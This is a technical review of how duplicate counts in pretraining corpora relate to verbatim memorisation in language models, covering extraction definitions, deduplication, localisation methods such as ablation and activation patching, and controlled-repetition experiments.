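# Duplicate counts in pretraining data and where language models store memorised text

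## Memorised text, duplicate counts and what it means to locate a memory

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of documents, by adjusting the numbers inside the network until it gives high probability to each next piece of text. Most of what the network learns is general, such as grammar and facts that many documents share. But when given the opening of certain passages, a model also produces the rest word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. It does this more often for passages that occur many times in the corpus, which raises the question of whether a model stores heavily repeated passages in parts of the network that ordinary language ability does not use.

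The question matters for privacy and copyright because the reproduced text may be someone's personal details or a published book. *Autocomplete*, from heise online, reports a Stanford study that extracted large parts of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The question also matters for removing data from trained models, because a developer could cut out a passage stored in its own parts of the model, but removing one that shares its parts with everything else would also remove some general ability.

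### Tokens and the parts of a transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A prefix is the run of tokens that the model is given to continue. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In greedy decoding, it appends the most probable token to the text and repeats the calculation. This process involves no randomness, so a given prefix has exactly one greedy continuation, which can be checked for a match with the training text.

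Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. The updates come from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones, assigns each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

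The entries of all these matrices are the weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Activations, such as the value of a neuron or of the residual stream at one position, exist only while the model processes a particular text. A memorised passage therefore has to be stored in the weights, although many experiments measure or alter activations. A component is anything in the network that a researcher can single out, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP neuron, a single weight, or a direction in weight space (a fixed pattern of change across many weights). Localisation is the attempt to identify the components that reproducing a memorised sequence depends on.

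### When a passage counts as memorised

The working definition of memorisation is behavioural. A sequence is memorised, or more exactly 32-extractable, if a model given its first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 without error under greedy decoding. In a much shorter example from the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around 7 billion parameters, given the first sentence of *Harry Potter* as far as "perfectly normal", continue with the four words "thank you very much".

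A match of this kind proves that the model can produce the passage, but not that it had to store it. The same researchers prompted Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training), with a medical list of enzyme abbreviations, and the model completed it exactly. The completed text occurs once in the Pile, the public corpus used to train Pythia. But a checkpoint saved before training had reached that text produced the same continuation, so the completion did not depend on having seen it. Presumably the model had already learned from other documents what the abbreviations stand for.

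Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, built a definition around that missing comparison. Counterfactual memorisation is how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on it:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly given all the preceding tokens. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then compared the models trained on a given document with those that were not. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. A template article about stock options, which appeared in the corpus in many versions with different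 company names, scored 0.04.

The models could have stored the template despite its low score, which means only that no single copy was responsible. If a document has ten copies, a random quarter of the corpus that lacks one of them still contains at least one of the other nine about 92 per cent of the time, so most comparison models have trained on the text too. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the score, whereas extraction increases with the number of copies. Their models were small and went through the data 60 times, far more than is normal, but the effect follows from the definition of the score and would also occur at other scales. A counterfactual for heavily repeated text requires withholding all the copies together.

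Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected every document opening for which a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25. For their 1.6-billion-parameter model this gave 151,598 sequences. They then deleted exact copies of these sequences from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of them. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the figure dropped to about 1 per cent, and most of the remaining completions followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

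Researchers disagree about how much this counts against extraction as evidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that a near-duplicate is effectively training data, so a model that completes a famous quotation after the exact copies are removed may have memorised a variant. Liu's own follow-up supports this objection. The team found near-duplicates for every surviving sequence it looked up in the original corpus, though it checked only a small sample because the search was resource-intensive. Still, the 40 per cent seems mostly to reflect near-duplicates that exact deletion missed, and only the last 1 per cent or so comes close to text the model could produce without having stored it.

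Cooper and colleagues propose a check that needs no retraining. A researcher runs the same extraction procedure on training passages and on comparable passages that the model cannot have trained on. The rate for the unseen passages is treated as the false-positive rate, meaning how often the model can reproduce text just because it is predictable. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. With a 50-token prefix and a 10-token continuation, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent, so about 24 per cent of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one match behind the 0.04 per cent turned out to be contamination. The 32-token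 standard lies between these lengths and probably produces a few false positives.

Those few matter more for localisation than for counting. The comparison gives a rate for a whole population without identifying the false ones, whereas localisation works on individual sequences. A researcher who looks for where the model stores a passage that it merely predicts will find general language mechanisms, and may wrongly report this as a finding about memory.

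The definition can also fail in the other direction, by missing text that a model stores but does not readily produce. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B assigned 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it assigned any part of a matched, more recent novel by the same author. Yet only 12.3 per cent of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 sampling attempts.

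### How researchers count copies

The duplicate count of a sequence is the number of times it occurs verbatim in the corpus. Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Copies of a passage are therefore next to each other in the list, and a single pass finds all repeats above a chosen length, in their case 50 tokens. In C4, a corpus of web pages, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding decoration 61,036 times.

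Exact matching misses a copy if even one character differs. Examples from Lee et al. include a sentence about leaving for California in 1979 that appears twice in a news corpus, once with an extra comma and different spacing, and an airline advertisement that recurs with different cities and months. To catch such near-duplicates, Lee et al. added MinHash, which reduces each document to its set of five-token runs and estimates the Jaccard index of two documents, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Pairs that score high then go through a slower, token-by-token comparison. Because MinHash compares whole documents, it overlooks a single paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages.

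Near-duplicates of a text can help a model memorise it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted 100 invented sequences of 100 tokens into books, ten copies of each, and trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model further on those books. They then measured how well the model's probabilities separated the inserted sequences from similar ones it had not been trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced it was still 0.68. A filter that looks for exact 50-token matches would miss copies with just four replacements, if these were spread evenly through the sequence.

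Shilov and colleagues also searched the Pile and found that almost 30 per cent of its duplicated sequences have at least one further copy that differs in four tokens or fewer, and 10 per cent have as many near-copies as exact copies. A duplicate count from exact matching is therefore a lower bound on how often the text appeared in training. Studies that sort memorised sequences by this count can misclassify them. For example, the scheme that divides sequences into recited, recollected and reconstructed uses five copies as one of its thresholds, so it would wrongly place a sequence with three exact copies and forty near-copies below that threshold.

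### Attribution, ablation and patching

Attribution ranks components by calculation, without changing the network. It usually uses the gradient, which measures how fast the probability of the memorised continuation would change if a given weight were changed slightly. Other versions rank neurons by how strongly they activate on the passage. Gradient attribution takes little compute, because one forward and one backward pass through the network give a gradient for every weight. The resulting shortlist does not establish that the passage depends on the components in it. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a weight, which may differ from the effect of removing it. A weight can also score high because every English sentence needs it, and subtracting the scores for ordinary text helps correct for this.

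Researchers test each shortlisted component by ablating it, which means setting it to zero, or to its average value over other texts, and running the model again. If the model no longer reproduces the passage, reproduction depended on that component, at least for that prompt. But the component may not store the passage. Removing a head that only carries the name "Dursley" forward to the right position would also stop the reproduction, though the head stores none of the sentence. Setting a component to zero can also give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use, so the failure may come from general disruption. Using average values reduces this risk. If ablation has no effect, the component may still be involved, because another component may do the same work.

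Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding value from a run on different text. This keeps the network's values realistic and lets an experiment target one layer at one token. Researchers can patch values from other text into the memorised run to see what breaks it, or patch values from the memorised run into another run to see whether they are enough to make the model produce the passage. The Stanford AI Lab did the first with the *Harry Potter* sentence, replacing parts of the residual stream with values from a random prompt. The word "thank" depended on the Dursleys' name in the prompt, whereas "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" that the model had just produced.

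Patching traces the path of information through one run. It does not identify the weights that hold the text, because the residual stream at layer 9 already contains the output of all the layers below. What the result shows also depends on the second run. A random prompt differs from the original in topic, grammar and everything else, so if the model then stops reproducing the text, something in the replaced value was needed, but the test does not show what. A prompt that differs in only one name gives a more precise result, but only about the effect of changing that name.

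### Dedicated components or shared machinery

One hypothesis is that a model stores memorised text in dedicated components, so that removing them stops it from reciting the text but leaves its other language abilities intact. This is especially plausible for heavily duplicated text, because a passage that appears thousands of times in training gives the model thousands of chances to lower its error on it, which could be enough for dedicated components to develop. A rival hypothesis is that the model recites text using the same attention heads and neurons that handle grammar and meaning, with the specific text spread thinly across them. One reason to expect this is that the usual training objective does not reward storing memorised text separately. Another is that a model that already predicts a sentence well has little more to store in order to memorise it.

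Researchers can distinguish dedicated components from shared machinery by removing the candidate components and measuring how much the model's performance drops on the memorised text and on ordinary text it has not memorised. If the components are dedicated, performance drops sharply on the memorised text and hardly changes on ordinary text, whereas if they are shared, it drops on both. The difference is a matter of degree, so researchers also remove the same number of components at random as a baseline. Testing other memorised passages shows whether the components serve one text or recitation in general.

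Slight damage can look like a clean removal in this test, because one wrong token among 32 is enough to make a sequence count as non-memorised, even if most of the text remains in the weights. The Stanford AI Lab encountered this problem with the first of Shakespeare's sonnets. After an attempt to make a model unlearn the poem, the model no longer continued it from the original prompt, but it produced the remaining words when the prompt included a few more lines. A selective loss is evidence for dedicated components only if it persists across several prompts with different starting points and wordings.

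## How the number of copies predicts whether a sequence is memorised

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the first corpus-wide measurement of how extraction depends on duplicate count. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Running the largest model on every training sequence would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew samples. Heavily duplicated text makes up a tiny part of the corpus, and a uniformly random sample would have contained almost none of it. They therefore sorted sequences by duplicate count into narrow buckets, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies, and took 1,000 from each. They did this for ten sequence lengths between 50 and 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 sequences. The model received all but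 the last 50 tokens of a sequence and had to produce those 50 exactly under greedy decoding. The 32-token standard requires a shorter continuation.

Between 2 and 900 copies, the fraction of extractable sequences followed a log-linear relation, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

fraction extractable ≈ a + b · log(duplicate count)

Each doubling of the number of copies raises the share of sequences extracted by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 5 to 10 copies has about the same effect as going from 400 to 800. With a 150-token prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6 per cent of sequences with 100 copies. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies. The relation can hold only over a limited range, since the share cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent.

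Model size and prompt length also had log-linear effects. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the extraction rate. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 33 per cent with 50-token prompts to 65 per cent with 450-token prompts. A study that uses 32-token prompts will therefore count many stored sequences as non-memorised.

These percentages come from a sample chosen to over-represent duplicates. When Carlini and colleagues sampled the Pile uniformly and used prompts of 950 tokens, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 7 per cent of sequences. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on a different web corpus, completed 2 per cent. They concluded that the larger model can reproduce at least 1 per cent of the Pile that GPT-2 XL cannot.

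### Deduplication

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its repeated passages, and the models trained without them memorised less. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million samples from each of two of these models without prompting them with text from the corpus. The model trained on deduplicated data produced about one-twentieth as much training text as the other.

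Kandpal and colleagues also measured how often a given training sequence appears in such unprompted output. In their models, a sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, whereas it would appear only ten times as often if a model reproduced the frequencies of its corpus. This relation is much steeper than the log-linear one, but it measures something different, because without a prompt the model has to generate the opening of the passage as well as the rest.

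Carlini and colleagues prompted Lee's models with sequences grouped by their duplicate count in the original C4. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, exact deduplication cut the share that could be extracted from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. Above roughly 100 copies it did not help, and sequences with at least 408 copies were still easier to extract than any others. They suspect that deduplication missed variants of the most common passages.

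### Why natural counts cannot show cause

The GPT-Neo measurements use duplicate counts that occurred naturally on the web, so a sequence with 500 copies differs from one with two in other ways. It is more likely to be a software licence, an advertisement or a legal notice, and such text may be easier for a model to learn regardless of how many copies there are.

Sequences with more copies are usually memorised more often, but there are exceptions. T5, a family of models that learn by restoring deleted tokens, memorised at least 6.2 per cent of sequences with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1 per cent of those with 159 to 196. Carlini and colleagues found that the group with fewer copies consisted mainly of whitespace. They also found exceptions in the Pile. Sequences that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorised despite a low count tended to be easy to complete, and the model failed on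 some sequences with thousands of copies, often by getting a few unimportant characters wrong.

GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, served as a control for predictability. It completed about 6 per cent of the balanced sample, mostly number series, repetitions and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. So most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was not text that any language model could guess. But the control identifies only text that is predictable from start to finish. A model may need fewer copies to memorise a passage it can half predict, and if much-copied passages are often half-predictable, part of the slope b comes from the kind of text rather than the number of copies.

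Deduplication experiments are better evidence because they change the number of copies of the same sequences and then retrain the model. But they also change the rest of the corpus and leave an unknown number of near-duplicates. The cleanest design is to choose the texts, assign each a duplicate count at random, and then train a model on them.

### Experiments that set the count

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained two models at each of two sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with insertions, which included book passages, Wikipedia passages about recent events, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched an insertion, so that the assigned count would be close to the true one. The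 insertions made up only 0.08 per cent of the 100-billion-token corpus, too little to reduce the model's general ability, as heavy repetition can.

Memorisation rose with the number of copies in most of the tests, and because that number was assigned at random, the kind of text cannot explain the rise. The number of copies needed depended on how memorisation was measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact reproduction only began to increase at 16. With biographies, when the prompt contained most of a person's other details, the model supplied the missing one with almost 100 per cent accuracy at 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the name. On three of the test sets, a single copy of a question improved the answers. The tested counts increase by a factor of four, so the exact thresholds between them are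 unknown.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2 per cent of them from public-domain books. They chose 500 book excerpts at random for each number of copies in the training data (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128). Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, enough to fill the model's context window, the text it processes at once. No model given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt reproduced the next 50 if the excerpt had fewer than 8 copies. At 8 copies, the largest model did so for 2 of the 500 excerpts. It reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 46 excerpts (9 per cent) at 32 copies, 131 (26 per cent) at 64 copies and 248 (50 per cent) at 128 copies.

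The table shows results for 500-token prompts and 500-token continuations. Overlap is a softer measure of memorisation. It is the longest series of tokens that the output and the true text share in the same order, not necessarily side by side, as a fraction of the true text. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so 1 means certainty.

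| Copies | Overlap, 1B model | Overlap, 8B model | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 19.1 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.183 | 0.372 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The overlap in this table follows an S-shaped curve more than a straight line, although Xu and colleagues regard their results as confirming the log-linear relation. The overlap stays at the level of unrelated text until the number of copies reaches a threshold, climbs steeply over two or three doublings and then flattens. The threshold is lower for the larger model. The straight line in the Pile may be an average over many such curves, with thresholds of a few copies for easy texts and hundreds for difficult ones.

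The perplexity columns matter more for localisation. Between one and eight copies, the larger model's perplexity falls from 16.1 to 3.4, while the overlap hardly changes. By the time a passage becomes extractable, the model has learned a lot about it. A researcher who uses text with eight copies as a non-memorised control is using text the model has partly stored.

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, controlled for predictability directly. They had a model that had never trained on their book excerpts score each one, and then divided the excerpts into 12 groups with almost identical average perplexity. Each group contained 2,810 excerpts of 4,096 tokens, with 1 to 128 exposures. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens. One model read everything from left to right. For the other, they cut each book excerpt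 at two random points and moved the middle piece to the end, so that the model learned to fill gaps. They gave half of its web text the same treatment.

They then tested ten places in every excerpt with a 100-token prompt. A 32-token continuation counted as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1 per cent under a common form of random sampling, a more lenient criterion than greedy decoding. The left-to-right model passed this test in 3,279 of 337,200 places, or 1.0 per cent, and the gap-filling model in 2,230, or 0.7 per cent. In the left-to-right model, extraction grew roughly with the logarithm of the count. In the gap-filling model, it grew roughly in proportion to the count, starting lower but overtaking the left-to-right model at 128 exposures. This is probably because the gap-filling model was trained on copies of each excerpt with cuts in different places every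 time, whereas the left-to-right model was trained on 128 identical copies. The log-linear relation therefore depends on how the copies are presented and does not hold for all neural networks. Each curve comes from a single model at this size, and neither extends beyond 128 exposures.

### What changes the effect of a given count

Corpus size is one factor in how much duplication increases memorisation. When Wei and colleagues put the same insertions into 500 billion tokens of web text rather than 100 billion, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly all tests. They conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. But the larger corpus also puts five times as much other text between copies, so the experiment does not separate the effect of relative frequency from that of spacing. Relative frequency also cannot be the whole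 explanation. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through a corpus roughly tripled the rate at which the model regenerated sequences, at every duplicate count, even though each sequence's share of the training data stayed the same.

The timing of the copies also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the copies during only one half or one quarter of each run. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised the texts. Checkpoints saved during training show that it had learned them and then forgotten them. Inserting the copies only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run.

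Whether early or late copies are memorised more strongly can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The fine-tuning experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) used eight copies of a planted secret and measured exposure, a score that is higher the more strongly a model prefers the secret to possible alternatives. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 for early copies and 13.3 for late ones. With a learning rate that shrank during training, it was 8.8 for early copies and 1.3 for late ones, presumably because the adjustments had become tiny by the time the late copies arrived. The number of tokens per adjustment also has some effect. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2 million with the same data, overlap at high duplicate counts increased by up to 0.15.

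Position in the context window can almost completely cancel the effect of duplication on extraction. Xu and colleagues found that recall was best when prompts came from the very start of the window and dropped sharply when they began just 64 or 128 tokens later. They then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with text from other books. At 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model's overlap on the remaining text was 0.181, no better than for unrelated passages. Its perplexity on this text still fell from 82 at one copy to 3.6 at 128, so the copies had changed the weights without making the text extractable. von Arx and Dieudonné also found far better recall at the beginnings of excerpts than at random points within them, which helps explain their low overall rates.

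Position also complicates the finding that longer prompts extract more memorised text. In Xu's smaller models, short prompts from the start of the window worked better than long ones, and extra length helped only when the prompt began later in the window.

Text complexity affects memorisation mainly when a sequence has few copies. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, took 150-token sequences from the Pile and measured the complexity of each by estimating how many independent directions are needed to describe the vectors that a separate language model assigns to its tokens. A passage from a privacy policy scored about 2, and a travel description of a lakeside town scored about 9. Among sequences with fewer than 10 copies, GPT-Neo models of every size memorised complex text less often. Between 10 and 100 copies, only the larger models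 showed this pattern. Between 100 and 1,000 copies, complexity made almost no difference. Simple text may also have had more copies within each of these wide ranges, but the results fit the idea that complex text needs more copies to cross its threshold.

Near-duplicates add to the effective number of copies, as altered copies did in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues. The altered copies had a stronger effect when the replacement tokens fit the context. Natural variants of a passage usually make sense, so they may reinforce one another more than randomly corrupted copies do. The experiment did not test extraction, so it does not show how many near-duplicates are needed to make a passage extractable.

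Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When training included many copies or paraphrases of each biography and the prompt gave only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after paraphrases than after exact copies. Paraphrasing apparently helps a model learn the content, whereas repeating the same wording leads it to recite the text.

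### Why memorised text is mostly much-copied text

Most studies of where memorised text is stored start by comparing memorised sequences with non-memorised ones. To illustrate this comparison with invented numbers, suppose a corpus contains a million distinct sequences, nearly all of which appear once, and the extraction rate is 0.1 per cent for sequences with one copy, 20 per cent for those with 10 copies and 40 per cent for those with 100.

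| Copies | Distinct sequences | Extraction rate | Memorised | Non-memorised | Share of memorised | Share of non-memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 989,010 | 31% | 99.22% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 | 7,200 | 56% | 0.72% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 | 13% | 0.06% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.319% | 3,190 | 996,810 | 100% | 100% |

Sequences with 10 or more copies are 1 per cent of the distinct sequences but 69 per cent of the memorised ones. Sequences with exactly 10 copies are about 63 times as common in the memorised set as among all distinct sequences, and those with 100 copies are about 125 times as common. These factors are the extraction rate at each count divided by the overall rate of 0.319 per cent. Memorised sequences have 18.5 copies on average, compared with 1.1 for non-memorised ones.

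The model might also have a neuron that is active on every sequence with 10 or more copies, whether or not the model can recite it, perhaps because the neuron responds to the style of licences and legal notices. It would be active on 69 per cent of memorised sequences and 0.8 per cent of non-memorised ones, a ratio of 88 to 1. A researcher who ranked neurons by this difference would put it near the top, even if it contributed nothing to recitation.

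One remedy is to compare sequences with the same count, such as the 1,800 memorised and 7,200 non-memorised sequences with 10 copies. The neuron is equally active in both groups, so it is no longer on the list. But some other difference must explain why the model memorised only some of these sequences. In a natural corpus, the memorised ones may be simpler, have more near-duplicates or have appeared later in training, and a component could respond to any of these differences.

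Comparing memorised sequences with each other has a similar problem. A model is unlikely to memorise a text from one copy, so the 990 single-copy sequences in the memorised set probably include many number series and stock phrases. If a study found that the model processes the single-copy sequences differently from memorised sequences with 100 copies, the reason could be that the single-copy ones are easier to predict.

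## Small transformers trained on text repeated a known number of times

Extraction rates do not show where repetition changes a network. Two studies trained transformers from scratch on data with known repetition, then examined their attention heads and MLP layers. One used ordinary text and measured how repetition harms general ability, while the other used random sequences and tested which weights store them.

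### The most harmful number of repeats

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each, mostly from web pages and books. In the main runs, 90 per cent of the tokens came from text the model read once, and 10 per cent from a small random sample it read repeatedly. The researchers kept these shares fixed and varied the sample's size, so a smaller sample meant more repeats. They measured the loss on separate text without repeats. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better and 0 means certainty.

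Repeating a large sample a few times or a tiny sample a great many times did little damage. The damage was greatest between these extremes. For a model with 800 million parameters, it peaked when the model read 0.1 per cent of the data about 100 times, which raised its loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Around this peak, the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which means that the model was memorising it. Larger models reached their peak at fewer repeats.

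Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the sample lowers the average training loss even if it makes the model worse at everything else. By their rough figures, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text and a 400-million-parameter model 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly but drops to the smaller model's level on the rest, its average loss is

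0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. With few repeats, the sample is too large to memorise and the model reads each text too rarely. With very many, the sample is so small that it takes up little capacity. In the middle range, the model can memorise the sample, but only by using a large part of its capacity.

Damage from training on repeated text can persist after a model has forgotten that text. When the researchers trained a badly affected model further on Python code, it soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch.

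### Damage to copying and induction heads

Some of the lost ability involves a known mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern already present in the prompt. If token A was followed by token B earlier and A now appears again, the head makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define such heads by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens:

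- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position, and the induction head uses this to find the position whose preceding token matches the current one. The rule works for any A and B, including a surname absent from the training data, so it is a general ability rather than stored text. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that ablating a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 per cent, to near chance.

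Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with a prompt that contained the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times. When repeated text made up 3 per cent of the training tokens, at the worst number of repeats, some models copied no better than normally trained models a third of their size. Their general loss was no worse than that of a model 15 per cent smaller. Prefix matching fell on average to the level of a model about 32 per cent smaller, although the paper also describes this drop as a factor of two. The extra damage to prefix matching appeared only when repeated text was a small share of the data.

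A one-layer model trained with 10 per cent repeated text completed "Pot" as "Potters" with a probability below 4 per cent at the name's later appearances, compared with over 97 per cent for the control model. A single layer cannot form an induction head, so repetition must also harm simpler kinds of copying. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a head with a simpler copying rule replaced the induction head in a two-layer model. They calculated each head's direct contribution to the output to see whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence for either.

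These results imply that heavily repeated text takes up capacity the model would otherwise use for general ability, but they do not show where the model stores that text. Loss on new text would rise whether the model stored the repeated text in dedicated components or shared ones, and Hernandez and colleagues did not run the ablations that could distinguish these cases.

A later study weakens the link between the peak in the loss and induction heads. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters and scaled the amount of training data with model size. They found the same kind of peak, at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At its worst point, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats using about two-thirds of the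 compute. They ran each setting only once.

They then produced a similar peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. Their regression is given only some of the variables that determine the answer. All copies of an example share the same values of the hidden variables, so the fit wrongly assigns their effect to the visible ones. Repetition gives that error more weight. A peak in the loss is therefore no evidence of competition between memorised text and induction heads. The copying and prefix-matching tests are more specific evidence.

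Repetition can also help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on lists of token pairs, where the model had to recall a given token's partner. When they asked about two of the tokens more often than the others across the training examples, the models learned the task up to twice as fast, even when tested without this imbalance. Too much repetition led the models to learn strategies that failed on the balanced test.

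The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a random sample of their corpus, but *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text from one domain. Repeating mathematical text four times raised the loss only slightly, whereas repeating Wikipedia text more than twice raised it much more.

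### Random sequences with unequal frequencies

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on random bits instead of language. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each, ranked them, and sampled the sequence of rank k with probability proportional to 1/k. This Zipf distribution also roughly describes word frequencies in natural language. Each training step used 256 sequences, so over the 200,000 steps of the 12-layer runs, the top-ranked sequence would appear about 4.2 million times and the last about 42 times. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP.

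A model can predict a random bit sequence better than chance only by remembering it. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised when the model predicted 90 per cent of its bits correctly, averaged over all positions. This criterion is looser than exact reproduction, but perfect accuracy is impossible because the first few bits are not enough to identify the sequence.

The models memorised the sequences roughly in order of frequency, so the rank of the least frequent sequence a model had memorised gave an estimate of how many it held. That number grew in proportion to the number of parameters, with the one-layer models storing about 0.5 bits per parameter and the 12-layer models about 1 bit.

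These capacities allow a rough check of Hernandez and colleagues' explanation for their peak. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token that a model would have to store. For their 800-million-parameter model, the repeated tenth of training contained 1 billion distinct tokens at 10 repeats, or 3.6 bits per parameter, which would exceed the model's capacity. At 100 repeats it contained 0.36 bits per parameter, which would take up between a third and three-quarters of the capacity. At 1,000 repeats it would take up less than a tenth. The observed peak near 100 repeats matches this well. But the same calculation for the largest model in Chudnovsky's study gives only about 0.06 bits per parameter at the peak. The models in that study trained on far less text for their size and may not have been able to use their full capacity, or the peak may have another cause.

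### Why later sequences need fewer presentations

The models memorised rarer sequences later, but after fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed, n, fell with rank k as n ∝ k^(−α), where α ≈ 0.7. A sequence that was ten times rarer therefore needed about a fifth as many presentations, but took about twice as long to learn because its presentations were ten times further apart. For the one-layer models, α was about 0.85.

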